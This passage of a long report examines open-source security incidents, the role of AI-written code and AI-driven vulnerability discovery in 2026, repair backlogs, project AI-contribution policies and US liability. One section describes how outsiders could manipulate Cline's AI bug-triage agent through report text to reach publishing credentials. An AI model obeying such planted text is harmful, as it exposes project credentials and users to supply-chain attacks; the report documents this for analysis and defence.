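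Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Still, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that the world largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks. In November the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The PHP Foundation says its leadership would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose repair had stalled. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation has also asked companies that run on PHP to pay for security work. Only a week before the release, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described that work as the job of a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. OpenSSL was in a similar position before Heartbleed.

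### The Java flaw of November 2026

OpenJDK is the free software that most Java programs need to run. Using an AI tool, a researcher at Calif took about an hour to find a memory error in OpenJDK's hand-written machine code for decoding Base64, a common way of representing data as text. Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) lists version 17.0.6, released in January 2023, and later versions as affected. Oracle released a fix on 17 November, the day Calif published its findings.

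*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Calif took control of test installations of several widely used products without logging in, including the login system Keycloak and the project tracker Jira. Two days after publication, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempted attacks but no confirmed successes.

Much of the press coverage repeated that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, which doesn't show how many have vulnerable servers. The faulty code runs only on certain newer Intel and AMD processors, so the same program can be safe on one machine and open to attack on another. A list of the program's packages would not reveal the flaw, which is in the software that runs the program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to also look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies'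 products, as Greig reports in *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (2026).

Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) attributes the flaw to the way shared software accumulates features. The faster decoder helps programs that process very large amounts of data, but every other program also received the code and its risk. The paper's second example is a flaw that had been in the Squid web proxy since 1997, in a module for a file-transfer method that few people still use. AI tools could add to this problem by letting developers write features in minutes, including ones few users need.

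### How far these accidents apply to AI-written code

All five flaws were mistakes in code that the projects' own developers had accepted and released. AI-written code enters projects the same way, and a missing length check is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. These incidents are therefore a fair guide to how an AI-written flaw could spread, how long it could stay hidden and how much work it could take to fix.

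These five incidents are weak evidence of how often such flaws occur. They are among the most serious of hundreds of thousands of published vulnerabilities, and most flaws are in code that far fewer programs use. The five flaws stayed hidden for a median of nearly four years, close to the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, but famous cases may not be typical. A flaw present for longer has had more time to spread, so it is more likely to become famous.

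In each of the five cases, a central project could publish a fix for everyone, but there would be no such project if an AI model repeated the same mistake in many separate programs.

An assessor should count the work and disruption of responding to a flaw as well as the damage from attacks. In the Log4j, PHP and Java cases, much of the documented harm was staff time and lost service, which organisations suffered even if nobody attacked them. The large number of flaws found in 2026 has made this harm more visible. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. It also cites November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration as a sign that rushed repairs were breaking things, though this link is less certain.

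### Deliberate compromise

In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, had stopped using it and handed it to a volunteer. The new maintainer added a dependency that later carried code to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet. The code was available for about seven weeks. A programmer found it while investigating an unexpected warning message. Millions of installations included the package, but the code was designed to act only inside Copay.

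The attack on xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, took much longer to prepare. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor into servers that used it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor five weeks later after noticing that logins on a test system took about half a second too long. It had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, and no attack using it is known. If Freund had ignored the delay, it would probably have entered the stable editions that most servers use.

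Two versions of a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in 2025. The first, which security companies discovered in September, stole maintainers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. It reached more than 500 packages. The second, in November, infected nearly 800 and published stolen credentials in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. Researchers noticed each wave within days, partly because the worms copied themselves openly. GitHub, which owns npm, responded by abolishing long-lived publishing credentials and requiring stronger login checks.

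These attacks can't be used to estimate how often AI-written code will fail by accident. Attackers choose popular packages or valuable targets, while an accidental flaw can occur anywhere. They also choose how visible to be. The worms were conspicuous and the xz code was carefully hidden, but neither resembles a mistake that does nothing until somebody notices it. The worms do show how quickly a new release can reach other people's computers, and a release with an accidental flaw reaches them the same way.

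### Weak build and publishing set-ups

Projects often automate tests and releases with workflows, files that tell GitHub which steps to run and when. A mistake in a workflow may never reach users, but it can give an outsider the credentials for publishing a package.

Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript programs, with several million downloads a week. On 21 August 2025, its developers merged a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests and handled text from outsiders unsafely. Somebody publicly pointed out the danger the same day, and the developers removed the workflow from the main branch the next day. An older branch still contained it, and an attacker used that copy to steal the project's npm credential.

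Harmful versions of Nx appeared on 26 August and stayed available for a little over five hours. They collected passwords and other credentials from programmers' computers and posted them in public repositories. The security company GitGuardian counted more than 2,300 distinct credentials. Attackers then used some of them to make thousands of private repositories public. Nx responded by switching to a publishing method that doesn't use a stored npm credential and by adding manual approval for releases.

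A similar incident hit Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026. Its developers had set up an AI agent in December to sort bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that outsiders could manipulate this agent through the text of a report and reach the project's publishing credentials. Khan reported this privately on 1 January and published it on 9 February after getting no adequate reply. Cline removed the workflow quickly but revoked the wrong credential. Eight days later somebody used the exposed one to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant. It was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the damage was small compared with what malware could have done. Cline has since stopped using stored credentials to publish on npm.

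In both cases the developers acted on a warning but left attackers one way in. The incidents are a partial guide to the risks of AI-written code. An AI tool could easily write an unsafe workflow by accident, and an audit that scans only released packages would miss it. But the harm comes from what an attacker publishes after exploiting the workflow, so neither the number of programs that depend on the faulty code nor its average lifetime gives a good estimate of the damage.

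### Whether an AI-written flaw has caused a serious incident

There is no confirmed case in which AI-written code introduced an accidental flaw into a shared component and the flaw led to attacks or an emergency response across many organisations. To count here, a case needs good evidence that an AI wrote the flawed code, such as a mark on the commit or a statement by the project.

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the PHP flaws predate AI coding tools. Otto and Foojay describe the faulty Java code as hand-written. React2Shell is recent enough for an AI tool to have played a part, but the React team's account doesn't mention one.

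Some commentators have blamed an AI tool for the unsafe Nx workflow. Nx's post-mortem describes the workflow's flaw and the forgotten branch, but doesn't list AI authorship as a cause. Even if an AI wrote the whole workflow, the attacker exploited a weak publishing set-up rather than a latent flaw in a released package. At Cline, the problem was an AI agent that outsiders could manipulate, not a flaw in AI-written code.

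The Vibe Security Radar lists flaws in shared components, including the one in wolfSSL, that it links to commits marked as made with AI. So AI tools have probably already put vulnerabilities into widely used packages. But a published and repaired vulnerability isn't by itself a serious incident. OpenClaw is harder to classify because each of its flaws is present on every computer that runs the affected version, but few other programs depend on it.

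### Breaches of single AI-built applications

The record is different for individual applications. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database open in early 2026, and the security company Wiz could read about 1.5 million access credentials and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he hadn't written a line of its code, which is good evidence that AI wrote it. The mistake also matches the missing permission checks that Deng and colleagues found in other AI-built applications. Moltbook could fix the flaw itself within hours because no other program contained its code.

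In February 2026, Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, set the price of one currency far too low and was left with about $1.8 million in unpaid debts. The loss was confined to that service. The security auditor Krum Pashov pointed out that the commits behind the change credited Claude as co-author, but that credit doesn't show whether the model or the programmer made the mistake.

Other claims that AI-written code caused an incident are weaker. After the dating-safety app Tea leaked about 72,000 images in July 2025, many people online blamed AI-written code. Tea said the images came from an older storage system with data from before February 2024. An early AI tool could still have helped write the code, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

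### How much the lack of a confirmed case means

The lack of a confirmed case in shared components is weak evidence that AI-written code is safe there. If published flaws last 49 months on average and follow the exponential pattern that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, only about 22% of those added a year ago would be public by now. Intense searching in 2026 may have raised that share, but researchers could investigate an unmarked flaw thoroughly and still not learn that an AI wrote it.

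Major failures are also too rare to show whether AI-written code is more or less safe than people's code. Suppose AI tools had written 5% (an invented figure) of the code in which such failures could arise, and that code were as risky as people's. The chance that none of five major flaws came from AI would be 0.95^5, or 77%. If AI-written code were twice as risky, the chance would still be about 61%.

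## Checking new code and clearing old flaws

Maintainers can reduce the number of flaws in a project by stopping new ones before a merge or by repairing old ones. Since April 2026, AI tools have made it much faster to find flaws, but repairs still depend on maintainers' time. The number of flaws is probably falling in a few heavily searched projects. No one yet knows whether it is falling across open source as a whole, where new code is also arriving much faster.

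### Human review

Reviewers miss many flaws even when they are looking for them. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better.

Evidence on agents' pull requests is less direct, because it shows which requests maintainers accepted, not which flaws they caught. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, cite a study of 157 projects in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. A rejection doesn't mean anyone noticed a flaw. Siddiq and colleagues found that complexity and wordiness predicted the rejection of agents' security-related pull requests better than explicit security topics did. Rabbi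 and Turzo found that these requests often failed because of inactivity or missing tests.

Checking new code mainly takes reviewers' time. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux kernel developer at Arm, announced in November 2026 that he would generally review only the areas he maintains. He said AI-generated work had grown from something he saw weekly to half of what he saw in review, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

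That is one developer's impression, and the kernel project could measure AI's share better than it has. In September Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, points out that nobody had checked whether AI was the cause, although the kernel already has a tag for disclosing AI-assisted work.

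### Static analysis

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six tools on 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 programs. Each tool missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but gave developers more warnings to read.

A project can run a scanner on every pull request at almost no cost, so even a tool that catches a third of flaws is worth having. The effort is in sorting real flaws from false alarms. AI tools can do some of the repairs. In the 2025 revision of their audit, Fu and colleagues gave scanner warnings to Copilot's chat assistant, which fixed up to 55.5% of the weaknesses.

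Scanners do worst when the mistake is something the programmer left out, such as a permission check.

### AI review

A language model can detect a missing check because it doesn't rely on fixed patterns. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested usually found the flaws in their own code when asked, but that test couldn't measure false alarms.

False alarms have been a problem for curl, a data-transfer tool built into many devices. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic later sent curl more reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 of these. curl's developers rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities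 and had not yet assessed nine.

Only six of the 25 assessed reports (24%) described a vulnerability. curl may have few serious flaws left to find, because people have searched it intensively for years. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took its curl figures from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg.

AI reviewers also tend to overstate how serious flaws are. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers therefore can't rely on the labels to decide which reports to read first.

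Checking findings more thoroughly before reporting them helps. KIberblick runs its own small AI search and reports a finding only after checking it and preparing evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. The extra work limits how many flaws it can report.

### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most of the memory errors that C and C++ allow. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that such errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code, and found that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. The Rust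 and older code are not directly comparable, because the older code does different jobs and people have had longer to find its flaws.

Adopting a memory-safe language such as Rust requires training programmers and rewriting code, and old C code keeps its flaws until someone replaces it. Anthropic (2026) lists published CVEs for flaws its models found in open-source software. About two thirds are memory errors, and Rust would have prevented most of these, but not all. One was in a Rust file in the network monitor Suricata, and Rust lets programmers switch off some protections in marked sections.

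Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors. The contributor's function that returns files would have the same path traversal flaw in Rust. JavaScript, the language of npm packages, is already memory-safe.

### The surge in discovery

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source organisations access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. The number of published vulnerabilities has since risen sharply. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by the afternoon of 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

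Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. This is his expert judgement rather than a count, because CVE records have no standard tag for flaws that AI found. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Invented entries, like those for SQLite, also add an unknown number to the total.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much larger figure for Glasswing, at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. This figure probably includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products, which Anthropic's public figures leave out. Companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE.

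Anthropic listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. That percentage can't be applied to the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The confirmed flaws also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The curl figures are lower partly because curl's maintainers were judging whether each report described a vulnerability in their project.

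Far fewer findings have led to fixes. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces them from the same page.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
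| Reported without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known repair doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of those were only days old, and others may be false alarms. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 repairs, only 15 more than in early September. KIberblick explains that 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every repair maintainers have released, even when the maintainers never replied. For measuring how many flaws have been removed, 629 is the better figure.

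The reports have added to maintainers' work. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down so they could design fixes. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because it was receiving so many. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Spread evenly over the 680 projects, that would be about $51,000 each, enough for some months of a programmer's time.

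### What types of flaw AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably found with flaws found by other means. The figures below come from Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The ratings are Google's own and differ from CVSS scores.

| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
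|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws are more serious on average than other flaws because more of them are rated medium risk and fewer are rated low. The share rated above medium is about the same. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers directing AI agents at infrastructure and at code that controls access. The figures therefore don't show that AI would find the same mix in an ordinary package.

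### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit very few published vulnerabilities. By Google's count, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about 0.23% of the year's vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed stable. The rates probably differ because the two organisations accept different evidence of an attack.

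The number of exploited flaws has still grown. Google recorded 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 11 a month to 18. Disclosures grew at a similar pace, so the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited barely changed. An assessor who looked only at that share would miss the increase in attacks.

Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck had identified two of the 442 as exploited, compared with about six expected at its general rate of 1.4%. Many of the 442 were recent, however, and attackers may yet use more of them. Later in November, attackers exploited a critical flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found in Drupal, a system for running websites. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* that US federal agencies had three days to install the fix.

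Attackers can also act quickly. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week.

Publishing a repair can help attackers, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn repairs and announcements into attacks faster, and its monthly averages fit this explanation. Attacks on zero-days, flaws that had no fix yet, rose from 8 a month to 11. The averages imply that attacks on already published flaws rose from roughly 3 a month to 7, which accounts for slightly more than half of the total growth.

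### How old the flaws are and who wrote them

No published count gives the age of the flaws found in 2026 or shows how many were in AI-written code. Anthropic's list gives each flaw's project and type but not the commit that introduced it. Several well-documented flaws predate AI coding tools, so people must have written them. They include the old flaws in PHP and Squid, and others that, according to Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026), had gone undetected for decades until Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found them.

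Other flaws are clearly recent. One on Anthropic's list is in a cryptography library's code for ML-DSA, a signature method that US authorities standardised in 2024. Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, half of them in frameworks for building agents. Much of that software is only a few years old, and AI tools could have written some of it.

The Vibe Security Radar, the best available evidence on authorship, linked only 0.7% of traceable advisories to AI-marked commits. Its scan ended in March, before Glasswing began, and missed unmarked code. Even so, a large majority of the flaws found in 2026 are probably in human-written code, because most of the code in old, widely used projects predates coding agents. The surge is therefore mainly evidence about the accumulated flaws in human-written code. Researchers could test this by tracing the 2026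 repairs back to the commits that introduced the flaws.

### AI-written repairs

AI tools also help to repair flaws. Segal and colleagues looked for signs of AI tools in the commits linked to GitHub's reviewed advisories. They found them for at most 1.1% of advisories in any month up to November 2025, and for 6.4% to 9.9% a month from July to September 2026. This growth resembles the general spread of AI tools, so it doesn't show that maintainers favour agents for security work.

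Segal and colleagues did not test whether the repairs worked, and some of the linked commits may contain only tests or copies of a repair for older versions. The advisories were about as severe as others from the same months, but twice as likely to concern server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server contact an address the outsider chooses. This difference may reflect which projects adopted agents early.

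Two studies examined agents' security-related pull requests, both drawing on the same set of 33,596 agent requests from August 2025 or earlier. Siddiq and colleagues classed 1,293 as security-related and Rabbi and Turzo only 675, so the results depend on what counts as security work. Siddiq and colleagues found that agents mostly added tests, documentation, safer settings and better error handling, and less often repaired a specific vulnerability. Maintainers merged the security-related requests less often than agents' other work and took longer to review them.

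Rabbi and Turzo ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new warning. The most common type, at 36% of all warnings, was for text-matching patterns that can stall a program by taking extremely long on certain inputs. Command injection and path traversal were the next most common.

Nobody checked whether the 853 warnings were real, and a test that imitates an attack can set off a scanner, so 15.4% isn't necessarily the share of repairs that made a program less safe. A single pull request, which the maintainers rejected, produced 109 of the warnings. The study didn't compare agents' repairs with people's, so it can't show whether agents add more flaws than people do when fixing old ones. Maintainers merged 52% of the 675 pull requests, including many with warnings.

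People's repairs fail too, as the incomplete fixes for Log4j and PHP showed, and a rushed repair can interrupt a service. Waiting is also risky, since attacks on PHP began before its fixes came out. Maintainers therefore have to weigh the risk of a bad repair against the risk that somebody else already knows about the flaw.

Warnings to users are also taking longer. GitHub's staff review advisories before its Dependabot service uses them to alert projects. GitHub's advisory database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with no more than 3,693 in any of the three previous years. For advisories that maintainers published on GitHub, the median wait for review has recently been about six days, up from 0.4 days in the years before September 2025. Advisories with AI-marked commits waited about as long as others from the same months.

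### Machine-checked proofs

Testing and review can find flaws, but a mathematical proof can rule out a defined type of flaw. In formal verification, someone states a property exactly, such as "this function never writes outside its memory", and then proves that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Because the checker verifies the proof, people don't have to trust the model that wrote it.

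Formal verification used to take too much labor for most software. Verifying the core of seL4, an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

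A proof covers only the property someone stated. For one of the libraries, written for RISC-V processors, Claude proved that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other types of mistake. A proof that the contributor's function never misuses memory would be valid even though the function returns private files. To rule that out, someone would have to think to state the rule about folders.

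The statement being proved can also be wrong. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the trusted definitions that made a theorem weaker than intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but the checker would have accepted a proof of the weaker one. The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper it verified, and it uncovered a real bug.

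Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that cheap proofs could end the race to repair one vulnerability after another. Galois specialises in such proofs, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The 123 libraries are a tiny part of open source, and a change to the code can require a new proof. For now, the method is most useful for small, stable components that many programs share, where one proof protects many users.

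### Whether the stock is falling

The best evidence that repair is catching up comes from Linux. In August Torvalds called very large updates a "new normal" and attributed the volume of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. In November he was more hopeful. The lead developer of eBPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs in isolation, had told him that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" but thought most other areas had not reached that point.

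Even if the claim is true, it means the queue of reported flaws is shrinking, which doesn't show that fewer latent flaws remain. The queue could shrink because the flaws are running out, or because people have finished using one generation of AI tools. In the second case, a stronger model could fill it again, as happened at Firefox.

When searchers keep finding the same flaws, it is some evidence that the supply is limited, because they may have already found a large part of what their tools can detect. By early November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. In an earlier post, VulnCheck noted that another company had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. But the jump in duplicates probably also reflects a change in record-keeping, and similar tools can produce matching findings while all missing the same other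 flaws.

New code also adds flaws while people are clearing old ones. The latest period for adding changes to Linux was the busiest on record, with 19,671 commits, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Some of those commits removed flaws, and others probably added new ones.

The invented example with 4,800 latent flaws shows why a doubling of CVEs doesn't establish that the stock of flaws is shrinking. In the example, programmers add 100 flaws a month and remove 100. If removals double to 200 and additions stay at 100, the stock starts to fall by about 2% a month. If additions also double, the stock stays at 4,800. Nobody has measured how fast additions are growing.

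Projects such as Firefox, where skilled teams repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, probably now have fewer flaws that current AI tools can detect. The case for a similar decline in other projects is much weaker. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, leaving 29% without a reply. Some of the maintainers who didn't reply may be busy, and others may have left their projects.

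Finding a flaw in an abandoned package without fixing it can make matters worse. Anthropic's policy is to publish details once a disclosure period ends, and anyone with a similar tool can find the same flaw sooner. Attackers then learn of it while users have no fix to install. Datadog's data suggest that this is not rare. Those users are safer only if someone takes over the package or they replace it.

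## Responsibility under project rules, licences, tool terms and US law

In an invented case, a contributor asks a coding agent to write a parser, code that reads a file and works out its structure, for an open-source photo library. The parser uses a length stated in the file without checking it, so it can write outside the memory set aside for it. The contributor skims the code and opens a pull request, and the unpaid maintainer merges it. A company builds the library into a home router that shares photos from a plugged-in hard drive. Two years later, an attacker uses the flaw to take over thousands of these routers and erase the files on the drives.

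In the United States, the customers' best claim is against the router company, but it could fail because courts may not treat erased files as damaged property. (EU law would give them a stronger claim.) The contributor and the maintainer would probably owe nothing. The AI tool maker's liability is the least settled, because US courts have hardly begun to decide when an AI system counts as a product.

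### The contributor and the project's rules

Projects decide for themselves whether to accept AI-written code. On 2 December 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 30 projects that ban it, including the video downloader yt-dlp and the browser engine Servo. Anyone can suggest a project for the list, so it doesn't show how common bans are.

Two Oracle-backed projects reached opposite conclusions about AI-generated contributions in April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Oracle's OpenJDK Bans Generative AI Contributions While Oracle's GraalVM Allows Them* (2026). OpenJDK bans AI-generated content because of concerns about the burden on reviewers, the security of critical systems and who owns the output. Contributors may use AI to study or debug the code, but they may not submit what it writes. Rewriting ten of 100 AI-generated lines doesn't make a submission acceptable, because the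 other 90 still break the rule.

GraalVM, a related set of tools for running programs, allows AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for all of it. Maintainers may reject a change that its contributor "cannot explain, defend, or maintain". Both projects use the same contributor agreement, which gives Oracle rights in contributors' code, so the doubts about ownership don't by themselves force a project to ban AI-written code.

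OpenJDK admits that nobody can reliably tell AI-written content from human work, so its ban on AI-written content depends mostly on contributors' honesty. A planned checkbox on each pull request will make that reliance more explicit. The ban also does not prevent human mistakes, such as the memory error Calif disclosed in November 2026 in OpenJDK's hand-written Base64 decoder.

The Linux kernel allows AI tools. Its policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, comply with the licence and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that looks for bugs must try to demonstrate any non-trivial bug, test the fix and state what it could not check. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

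The kernel's disclosure rule lasted only a few months. Under the policy in Linux kernel 7.0, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed a tag reading only "LLM", because the names gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, passed the proposal on to other developers and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

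The shorter tag didn't solve the problem. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in the next kernel version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. In October the developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the rule. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, replied that clear expectations are useful even if some people don't meet them. Torvalds objected to any rule about which tools people use, and said what matters is whether they understand their code. By early November the kernel's policy no longer asked for the tag.

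LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that nobody will now be able to tell whether a language model introduced a terrible defect. It also quotes a report that maintainers still want to be told how a patch was made, but in the cover letter, the message sent with a set of patches. The objection is partly right, because a tag, where present, was useful evidence and stayed with the commit for as long as the code did. Anyone tracing the router's flaw would have to search old emails instead.

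LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, requires labels on substantial AI-written content. It says the labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track which code an AI wrote. Debian, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, voted in August 2026 to encourage disclosure without requiring it. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the vote added no new check, so Debian relies on its existing human review.

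| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenJDK | Banned | Contributors will confirm that they comply |
| GraalVM | Allowed | Encouraged |
| Linux kernel | Allowed | No tag since autumn 2026 |
| LLVM | Allowed after human review | Required for substantial content |
| Debian | Allowed after human review | Encouraged |

### What it means to answer for the code

Kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each commit, and the kernel's policy forbids AI agents from adding one. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about where the code came from. *Code provenance*, a policy of the hardware emulator QEMU, explains that contributors use the line to indicate that they are legally permitted to contribute. A contributor who signs off code is not promising that it is secure.

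When the QEMU developer Daniel Berrangé proposed that project's ban in 2023, he wrote that sign-off rules "serve to shift legal risk/exposure away from the project" and towards the contributor. He was discussing the origin and licensing of code. The rules could shift that risk because a copyright owner may have a claim against whoever copied the code, but they give the router's customers no such claim over a security flaw.

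Within the project, a contributor who takes full responsibility has to answer reviewers' questions and fix mistakes, and may lose the maintainers' trust. The project can reject the contributor's future pull requests, but it can't make the contributor compensate customers.

The customers could still sue the contributor for negligence. They would have to show that he owed them a duty of care, that he fell short of it and that this caused a loss the law compensates. The project's rules could help them show that he fell short, because a contributor who submitted code without reading it did less than his own community expects. But US courts are reluctant to find a duty to thousands of strangers when nobody was physically hurt. If the contributor wrote the parser as part of his job, his employer would normally be liable for his negligence, and the employer is more likely to have the money to pay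 damages.

Rules that depend on a responsible person fail if an agent submits code by itself. OpenInfra, a foundation that supports infrastructure software, generally rejects fully autonomous submissions because they would leave no accountable party to maintain the work. LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval, except for a maintenance bot. Similarly, under GitHub's terms of service, in force since April 2026, a human must set up each account that only runs automated tasks, and the account's owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

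### The maintainer and the "as is" clause

Almost every open-source licence disclaims responsibility for defects. The MIT licence provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind, express or implied", and exempts the authors from liability for "any claim, damages or other liability". The Apache 2.0 licence makes each user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". It lets a company that redistributes the software offer customers a warranty, but only on the company's own behalf.

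These clauses are effective against the router company. It could copy the photo library only under the licence, and US commercial law generally lets a supplier exclude implied promises of quality with words such as "as is". A clause that excludes liability for ordinary negligence usually holds between businesses too, but most states don't enforce one that excludes liability for gross negligence or deliberate harm. The Apache licence allows for this with an exception for liability that the law requires, "such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts".

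The customers never agreed to the library's licence, so it doesn't settle their claim against the maintainer. The maintainer's main protection is the difficulty of proving that he or she owed them a duty. A maintainer who accepts a plausible parser after ordinary review has probably not been careless, since hired reviewers missed known flaws even when they were looking for them. The answer could change if somebody had reported the flaw and the maintainer had told users that the library was safe.

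The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers for non-profit organisations from claims of ordinary negligence. A maintainer who works through a software foundation might qualify, but one who runs a project alone from a personal account probably would not, because there is no organisation to volunteer for.

Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products. An unpaid maintainer who publishes code as a hobby is outside that group, but a company that gives away a library to sell a paid version is much closer to it.

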